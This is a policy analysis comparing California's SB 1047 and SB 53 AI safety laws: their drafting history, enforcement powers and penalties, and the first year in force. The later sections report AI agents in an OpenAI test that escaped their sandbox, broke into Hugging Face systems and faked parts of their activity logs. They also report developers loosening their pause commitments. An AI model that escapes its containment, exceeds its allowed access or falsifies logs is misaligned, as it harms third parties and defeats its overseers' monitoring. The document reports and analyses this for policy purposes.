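SB 53 meets more of Anthropic's requests than SB 1047, the bill they were written for. It does not meet the request on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

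Wiener said that the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the limit on civil penalties to worries about "premature enforcement" and the end of the Frontier Model Division to worries about institutional overhead. Neither Anthropic's letter nor Calvin's overview contains a constitutional argument. Anthropic used the word "vague" about the Division's mandate and a catch-all category of harm, but only in its everyday sense.

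On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company was still uneasy about court orders issued before any harm had occurred and about how the state would regulate auditors. It warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval. It said "harder incentives" were also needed, such as liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

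### The opponents' constitutional arguments

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most direct constitutional argument against the wording that Wiener changed. In a letter to him on 2 August 2024, it complained that the bill described "reasonable assurance" only as something short of certainty. It added that vague laws, "particularly those that attach criminal penalties, may be unconstitutional". Less than two weeks later, Wiener announced that he was dropping both that phrase and the perjury clause.

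That sequence is the best evidence that vagueness played some part in the August amendments, but it isn't strong, because Anthropic had asked for the perjury change ten days before Andreessen Horowitz wrote, and Wiener credited Anthropic. The investors' leading constitutional claim was that the bill interfered with interstate commerce, and they also objected that it covered developers with no connection to California. Calvin's list contains no amendment on either point.

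Andreessen Horowitz came close to making a compelled-speech argument but did not make one. It objected that officers would have to swear to judgments about the size of uncertain risks, and predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, making the certificates less informative. It presented this as a problem of cost and criminal liability. Its letter cited only two free speech cases, both in a footnote and by analogy, to support the point that unclear laws can discourage lawful activity.

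Other opponents made a different First Amendment argument. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens, arguing that computer code is speech. The critics that Lawfare answered made related arguments about model weights and outputs. If those arguments had worried Wiener, the ban on releasing dangerous models would have been the provision to change, but he kept it.

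He also increased the speech the bill required by making developers publish their protocols and audit reports. Anthropic had suggested publishing the protocols. He is unlikely to have been trying to avoid a compelled-speech challenge, since he replaced a filing with a public document.

The amendments did not satisfy most of the industry. On 23 August, a coalition acknowledged in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that Wiener had dealt with perjury, but said the bill still left developers with "untenable liability risks". The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with adding flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems with the bill's design. They had already written to Newsom on 15 August, the day the amendments were announced.

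### What the veto message asked for

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after both Ninth Circuit rulings had been issued. In the long passage of his veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes in its September analysis of SB 53, he objects to the bill's scope and does not mention free speech or vagueness. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anybody was using the model in a risky setting.

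Newsom wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities were heading. Some opponents had told him that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). He partly agreed that the bill was premature but rejected the idea that California had no role. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

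SB 53 does not follow easily from Newsom's veto message. The new law keeps SB 1047's computation threshold, and its revenue test means that a small company with a dangerous model has few obligations. Trade groups complained about this in September 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom also did not ask the legislature to abandon the duty of reasonable care, at least in the passage the committee quotes. Wiener could have responded with a bill that kept that duty and applied it to models in dangerous uses.

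Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, which may mean he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill.

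The group argues for transparency because AI labs know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and dangers, so officials and outside researchers can't make good policy unless the labs share what they know. The report compares this with the tobacco industry, which hid its own research on smoking and cancer. It also argues that publication can improve competition, because customers and critics notice when one company's precautions are worse than another's.

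The "verify" half of the slogan matters as much. The experts wrote that transparency is "not sufficient", since developers can disclose only what they know and don't fully understand their own models. Outside evaluators would bring more people, more varied expertise and independence from the company. The group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious environmental harm, and thought independent assessment might have led governments to act sooner. It also saw a benefit for companies, because verified compliance with good practice might expose them to less liability than waiting for lawsuits.

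The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes these passages from the report in its July analysis of SB 53. None of them relies on the First Amendment or the vagueness doctrine. They justify a disclosure law, but they don't explain why SB 53 ended up without a duty of care or audits.

### How the outside standard disappeared

Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 53's disclosure duties three weeks after the governor's experts published their report, and he said the duties drew on its recommendations. That version of the bill already set no standard for how safe a model or a plan had to be, so the lobbying over SB 53 that summer can't explain the missing standard, though the lobbying of 2024 might.

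Supporters attributed the change to a lack of evidence. The committee quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by nearly 100 experts, which warns that early rules might prove ineffective, while waiting might leave society unprepared. Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the bill would address severe risks and "gather more evidence" about them without prescribing technical standards.

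This is a good reason to leave numbers out of a statute but a weaker reason to drop reasonable care. A court can find that a lab was careless in running no tests at all without knowing what score should have counted as passing. A defender of SB 53 could answer that judges would lack the same evidence and might rely too much on hindsight. But in 2024 Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It proposed that companies should be free to experiment and should be liable if a catastrophe showed that their plans were poor.

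Anthropic's influence is visible in 2025 too. The company published a proposal for a transparency law on 7 July, the day before Wiener amended SB 53. The committee then added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill, noting that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it praised disclosure as an alternative to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". That was a harsh description of SB 1047, since in August 2024 Anthropic had called the bill's safety plans flexible, with details "up to" each company.

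### The cuts of September 2025

The reasons for the last round of changes are better documented. In its September analysis, the committee lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including removing the audits and lowering the maximum penalty. The committee also notes that the audits were in line with the advice of the governor's expert working group, so that advice can't have been the reason for removing them.

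Industry didn't win every point. The July amendments had set penalties in tiers, starting at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and gave a company 30 days to correct a first violation of that kind. The final bill dropped both the tiers and the grace period. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million.

Some of the cuts happen to reduce how much opinion a company must publish. It no longer has to give its reasons for releasing a model, for instance, and its assessments of internal use go to the state as confidential summaries. Concern about compelled speech might explain the removal of the published reasons. It explains the confidential summaries less well, since confidentiality had not saved the design code reports in court. The trade groups' recorded objections were about trade secrets and security. Even after the change, the groups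 feared that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries.

### Weighing the explanations

The documents mention the two constitutional doctrines only occasionally.

| Source | Free speech | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, before the August 2024 amendments | Yes, about restrictions on code | As a practical complaint |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | No | As a practical complaint |
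| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 | Two cases in a footnote | Yes, as a constitutional argument |
| Calvin, August 2024 | No | No |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | No | As a practical complaint about ambiguity |
| Newsom's veto message, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it | No | No |
| Trade groups on SB 53, September 2025, as quoted in the same analysis | No | As a practical complaint about whistleblower terms |

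If the bill's opponents had regarded compelled speech as a serious threat to the certificate, they would probably have raised it in at least one of these letters. They had every reason to use a good constitutional argument, and they used several others. The silence of Wiener and his allies is weak evidence, because a senator rarely announces that his own bill may be unconstitutional, and his lawyers' advice would normally stay private.

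There is some evidence that concern about unconstitutional vagueness was a minor reason for the August 2024 amendments. The evidence that concern about compelled speech played a part is much weaker, and the July 2025 text counts against that explanation. Less than a year after the Ninth Circuit had objected to compelled opinions about harm, that version required a company to publish its reasoning if it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

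Industry pressure is the best-supported explanation for the August 2024 changes, since Wiener named the company he was responding to. According to the committee, it also explains most of the September 2025 cuts. The evidence that it led to the removal of the duty of care is less direct. Developers had fought liability throughout 2024, and Wiener had good reason to expect them to do so again, but none of the sources quotes him giving that as his reason.

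Nearly every document that favored a lighter law, from Anthropic's first letter to the sponsors' case for SB 53, cited a **lack of evidence**. People seem to have believed this argument, and it explains why neither bill set a numerical limit on danger. It can't explain why the audits were dropped, because audits would have produced evidence.

**The need for the governor's signature** is probably the main reason SB 53 has no duty of care, though this is an inference. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which included one, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Wiener then waited for the report by the governor's experts, cited it in the title of his announcement, and negotiated the final text with the administration. Industry pressure may also have worked partly through Newsom, since opponents of SB 1047 had sent him many of their last appeals.

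## What the first year showed

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

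### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards for any model in that category, to prevent it from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

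The two sides therefore agree on most of what happened. OpenAI says it didn't have to apply the extra safeguards, and doesn't claim that it did. They disagree about whether the framework sets one condition or two, and whether the model met the second.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. A company that explains its old wording in a model's safety report avoids SB 53's procedure for changing a framework. This is harmless if the explanation is a fair reading, but otherwise the company has changed its promise without changing the document.

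OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as high anyway. It also lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the model fell short.

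The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the same month that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. No public finding or lawsuit over the release has followed. If the state did sue, it would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, since the company has published a separate document for legal purposes. It would then have to persuade a judge to penalize OpenAI for violating a sentence that the company calls ambiguous.

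### What developers promised to do at a dangerous threshold

SB 53 creates no public register of the companies it covers, so outsiders have to look for each framework on the company's website. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Like OpenAI, it kept its older, better-known safety policy alongside the new framework. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

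The older policies show what the companies were willing to promise before the law attached legal consequences to those promises. The table compares four of them as they stood when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

| Developer | What it would do when a model became dangerous enough | Escape clause or qualification |
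|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Add stronger safeguards, and pause training if it could not | Might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Release a "high" model only with sufficient safeguards, and protect a "critical" one during development too | "May adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
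| Google DeepMind | Release the model only after an internal body had judged the case for its safety adequate | Presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, worth much less if competitors ignore them |
| Meta | Stop development at the highest level of risk, and withhold the model at the next level down | Counts a model as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe |

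All four policies made safety depend partly on competitors, though Meta's did so less openly. If a competitor's model already gave terrorists the same help, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable anything. OpenAI put the most conditions on its exception. It would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This is much stricter than letting a company lower its safeguards to match its least careful competitor, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

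### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify which capabilities would lead them to pause development.

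Low scores are partly due to the state of the science. AI developers have nothing like the decades of accident records that let airlines set numerical limits on risk. But SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would score 52 percent. Each of those practices was feasible for at least one developer, but SB 53 doesn't require the others to adopt them.

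The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. A panel of independent experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a 2026 edition that covered nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels. The institute supported SB 1047 and is not neutral about regulation, but this finding is easy to check because the companies published both the old and new versions of their policies.

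### Anthropic withdraws its pause

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example from the law's first year. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now planned to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on risk.

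Anthropic argued that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, and critics can't refute it just by pointing to the company's old promise. But it depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, which nobody has observed. Almost any company could also use it to justify skipping almost any burdensome precaution, as long as another developer was less careful.

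SB 53 gave the state little power over the change. Anthropic published the new version and its justification together, well within the 30 days the law allows. The promise to pause was also in the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the compliance framework, so the law may not have covered it. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned Newsom that if the law required only transparency, a company with weak safety practices would risk only public disapproval. When Anthropic withdrew its own most demanding promise eighteen months later, public disapproval was the main consequence.

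SB 53 did not cause all of this loosening. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, three months before Wiener put disclosure duties into the bill, and Anthropic cited competition, not legal risk, as its reason. The revisions are consistent with the prediction that companies would promise less once promises became enforceable, but commercial pressure explains them at least as well.

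Reaching a threshold can still lead a developer to pause work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some of its work after its Astra model reached a critical threshold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But by then, one of the company's own tests had harmed an outsider.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped one of its internal test environments and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

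The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | How it applied to Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody died or was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody died or was injured |
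| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The incident falls outside the third category because that category requires "death or bodily injury", though it otherwise fits well. Even if a model escaped its developer's control and broke into a hundred companies, the clause would not apply unless someone was hurt.

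The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze it phrase by phrase. They were unsure whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques", since in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. That part of the test now looks easier to meet, because in late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

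The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, although KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

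The most difficult phrase is "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the incident doesn't easily meet this standard because it is too far removed from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They acknowledge that a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself can do more harm, but say the same is true of most improvements in AI.

On the other hand, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could begin. OpenAI's agents did both, so an official could reasonably conclude that the incident showed two of the law's danger signs and lacked only the scale. Even then, the word "increased" is a problem. An incident may reveal that a model was already more dangerous than its developer thought without making it more dangerous, so a literal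 reader could say that it demonstrates a high risk but not an increased one.

This makes the duty somewhat circular. A developer must report a deception only if it shows greater risk, but the state may need the report to find out whether it does. Meanwhile, the developer makes the first judgment about its own incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended this to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but few people had asked for such broad reporting.

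Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, since the earlier bill didn't require deception or an injury. But its final text covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument about how dangerous the incident was.

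### What a report would have told anyone

Even a compulsory report might have added little. Arnold and Llerena say it must contain not much more than the date and a brief summary. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests. The state shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions for what a company calls its trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing summaries in 2027. Under the text on Counsel Stack, the summaries must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

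As a result, nobody outside the government and the companies can say how many incidents, if any, developers reported in 2026. The absence of known reports could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that the reports are confidential.

Most of what the public learned about the Hugging Face incident came from the two companies involved and from investigators OpenAI allowed in. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An Attorney General would need to answer both questions to decide whether the company had followed its framework.

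The duty to follow a framework is separate from the reporting rules. If OpenAI's framework promised constant human monitoring of dangerous tests, for instance, and nobody was watching, the company broke the law whether or not it had to report the result. An incident can therefore be evidence of a violation even when the company doesn't have to report it.

### The state turns to older laws

Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, and his office had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control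 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The last part of the quotation sounds like a case under SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute instead. A company can also break an internal policy without violating SB 53, unless its published framework contains the same rule or the company misled the public about catastrophic risk.

The older laws let the state challenge dangerous testing directly, without first finding a promise that prohibited it. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties and an order that would change how OpenAI works, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). SB 53 could still become part of the case, since unfair competition includes breaking other laws. But as of early December 2026, no action to collect SB 53's own penalties was on public record.

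In August, OpenAI said it was restricting internet access in its tests, isolating them better and spending more on monitoring. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Private groups can't sue under SB 53, and some have taken the same route as the state. In November four organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Every company covered by SB 53 is supposed to have published its plan, but only a court applying another law could decide whether the plan is realistic.

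## What the state gave up and what it gained

SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a company's safety plan was good enough without relying on another law. California never gained that power because Newsom vetoed the bill, and Wiener left it out of SB 53. The new law does give the state some powers that SB 1047 lacked.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standard | Reasonable care against critical harm | None |
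| Releasing a model | Banned at an unreasonable risk | No ban beyond what the company's framework promises |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a protocol | A framework, with contents the company chooses |
| Shutdown | The company must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Results of risk assessments | Sent to the Attorney General | Summaries published with each new model |
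| In-house use | Banned at an unreasonable risk, except for training and reasonable evaluation | Covered by the framework, with regular summaries to the state |
| Court orders | Available without harm | Not mentioned |
| Fine without harm or an imminent threat | None for breaking the safety rules | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Fine with harm or an imminent threat | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
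| Damages | Yes, including punitive damages | Not mentioned |
| Large computing clusters | Operators must check their customers | No rules |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 |

### The standard and the release ban

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have affected companies even if the Attorney General had never sued. Before each release, a lab's lawyers would have had to consider whether a judge would find its precautions reasonable. Under SB 53, they need to consider only whether the lab followed its own published safety framework, which they can help write.

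The release ban went further, because the state could have asked a court to keep a dangerous model off the market. But a developer didn't have to notify the state before a release, and its first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days afterward, so the Attorney General would often have learned of the danger after the model was on sale. A court could still have ordered the company to switch off a model running on its own servers, but not copies that other people had downloaded. According to Brookings, someone could strip the safeguards from the leading downloadable models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

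The ban also exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". An accident during a lab's own tests, like the Hugging Face incident, would have violated the ban only if the tests were unreasonable. The state might have had a better case under SB 1047's separate duty to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures", a duty that began before training.

### Security, shutdown and computing clusters

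The Future of Privacy Forum lists the duties before training among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. SB 53 still requires a large developer to have a framework once it starts training, so the Forum's description of the law as focused on deployment is a little too simple. But the developer decides how strict its framework is. SB 1047 required reasonable protection even against sophisticated attackers, so a lab that kept its model weights on a poorly protected server would have violated it. Under SB 53, that lab is in violation only if it promised better protection in its framework.

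Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group, argued that it would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies they have given away. Brookings notes that the final amendments dealt with this by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer". The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that relied on the model. The remaining requirement, that a lab be able to turn off its own machines, was fairly modest. Under SB 53, a lab can still promise this in its framework but doesn't have to.

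SB 1047's rules for computing clusters have attracted less attention. They would have applied to anyone renting out enough computing power to train a covered model. These operators would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. The Attorney General could have requested records of these checks, which would have helped the state find developers that hadn't identified themselves. SB 53 has no similar rules, although its main duties depend partly on how much computation a company has used.

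### Audits and insiders

SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with all of the developer's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report that identified any violations and assessed whether compliance staff had enough authority. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full version. The audits once proposed for SB 53 would have covered only the developer's own plan.

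The first audits under SB 1047 would have been due in 2026. They might not have been good, because a careful auditor would have had few accepted standards to apply. But even a mediocre audit would have given the state a document from someone other than the developer. The legislature has since returned to outside checks in another form.

For now, the state relies heavily on insiders, and SB 53 protects fewer of them than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A software engineer without those duties who notices a skipped test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety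 Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes to SB 53.

### What the Attorney General could ask a court to do

Brookings wrote that after the August 2024 amendments, the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The California Legislature's final text was less restrictive. It required harm or an imminent threat only for the large fines, and the harm didn't have to be critical, so damage to one customer's servers would have been enough. Injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, had no such requirement.

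If an audit had found that a lab was skipping half the tests in its protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order the lab to run them before its next release, even if nobody had been hurt. The state could also have sought damages and legal fees. If affiliated companies had deliberately structured themselves to avoid liability, the court could have held them all responsible.

SB 53 gives the Attorney General one remedy, a civil penalty. The office can still sue under older laws, as it did in the November suit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta is seeking a court order and wants the company to give up any profits from its risky practices. SB 53 does not expressly provide for either remedy.

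OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. Whether or not that is a good defense, relying on older laws has a drawback. A lawsuit deals with one company's conduct, whereas SB 1047's duties would have applied to every developer of a covered model from the start.

### The penalties in dollars

SB 1047's large fines depended on what the computation used to train a model would have cost at average cloud prices. The table gives the highest possible fine for two training runs. (A run costing exactly $100 million would have fallen just outside SB 1047, so the first column of figures is for a run slightly above that.)

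| Violation | SB 1047, $100 million run | SB 1047, $1 billion run | SB 53, either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm or imminent threat | No fine | No fine | $1 million |
| First, with harm or an imminent threat | $10 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Later, with harm or an imminent threat | $30 million | $300 million | $1 million |

OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. SB 1047's fines would have ranged from $10 million, which is less than two hours' revenue, to $300 million, which is a little over two days' revenue, or 0.6 percent of a year's.

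SB 1047 could have penalized a smaller company far more severely than SB 53. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue and a $1 billion training run could have owed 60 percent of that revenue for a later violation, compared with a maximum of 0.2 percent under SB 53.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company promised to run a test on every model and skipped it for ten, a court would probably count ten breaches and could impose up to $10 million in penalties. It would take 100 breaches to match SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation on the $1 billion training run.

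Whether SB 1047 or SB 53 threatened larger fines overall depends on how often violations are dangerous. If both laws cover the same first violations, the state catches them equally often and courts always impose the maximum, SB 1047's fines for the $1 billion run are larger on average when more than one violation in 100 leads to harm or an imminent threat. At that rate, 1% of SB 1047's $100 million maximum equals SB 53's $1 million maximum. For the $100 million run, the break-even rate is one in ten. SB 1047 was therefore tougher than SB 53 on violations with a serious chance of hurting someone, but more lenient on routine lapses.

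For a company as large as OpenAI, a court order delaying a new model could easily have cost more than either fine. If the model accounted for 5 percent of $50 billion in yearly revenue, a one-month delay would cost about $208 million. Losing SB 1047's injunction clause therefore matters at least as much as the lower fines, unless the courts let the state get similar orders through unfair competition law.

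### What SB 53 added

Most clearly, the state gained the power to fine a company for breaking a safety promise before anyone is hurt. Forlini reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken a commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control. If the allegation is right and the commitment was part of OpenAI's framework, SB 53 allows a fine. Under SB 1047, a court could have ordered OpenAI to carry out the commitment if it was part of the company's protocol, but the company could have been fined only if the failure had caused harm or an imminent threat.

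SB 53 also has its own ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. SB 1047 banned false statements about a developer's protocol only where they already violated another state law, so that ban added little to existing law.

The public also learns more about individual models. SB 1047 required companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, but the developer's assessment of a particular model went to the Attorney General. Under SB 53, large developers publish a summary of their assessment with each new model. If the company reports a bad result clearly, customers can see it without waiting for the state to act.

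Supporters can also point to SB 53's coverage of internal use, but this gain is smaller than it first appears, since SB 1047 would have banned most in-house use of an unreasonably risky model. SB 53 does add regular reporting, with summaries of internal-use assessments normally due every three months, whether or not the company ever releases the model. SB 1047 would have required one statement soon after a company first used a model, and yearly ones only while it remained in "commercial or public use", which might not have included a model used only for research.

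Finally, SB 53 became law, while the $300 million fine in the vetoed bill can't deter anyone. New York's legislature passed a release ban and fines of up to $30 million in the original RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A bill with an outside standard could therefore still get through a state legislature in 2025, though Newsom's signature would have been harder to get. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for instance, can't fill gaps in the state law.

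### A reckless release that breaks no promise

Critics argue that Wiener traded away too much, because a company can limit its risk by promising little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes a law weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

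Defenders mainly answer that disclosure produces evidence for better rules later and that ordinary negligence law still applies. In its findings, the legislature refers to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and acknowledges that more legislation may be needed if smaller developers become dangerous. On liability, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener advertised the July 2025 amendments with the words "No liability". That is accurate only in the sense that SB 53 adds no new liability for harm, since the law expressly leaves companies' other legal duties in place.

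In a hypothetical case, a company has a model that can take over a water plant's control systems without human help. Its safety framework permits the release of such a model as long as the company bans abusive accounts within 24 hours of detecting them. In tests, the model takes over a simulated plant in two hours. The company publishes the rule and the test result and releases the model, and most outside experts call the release reckless.

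The critics are right that the Attorney General has no obvious claim against the company under SB 53, because it published its documents, told the truth and followed its framework. They are also right that a competitor that promised to ban accounts within one hour, and once took 90 minutes, would have broken the law.

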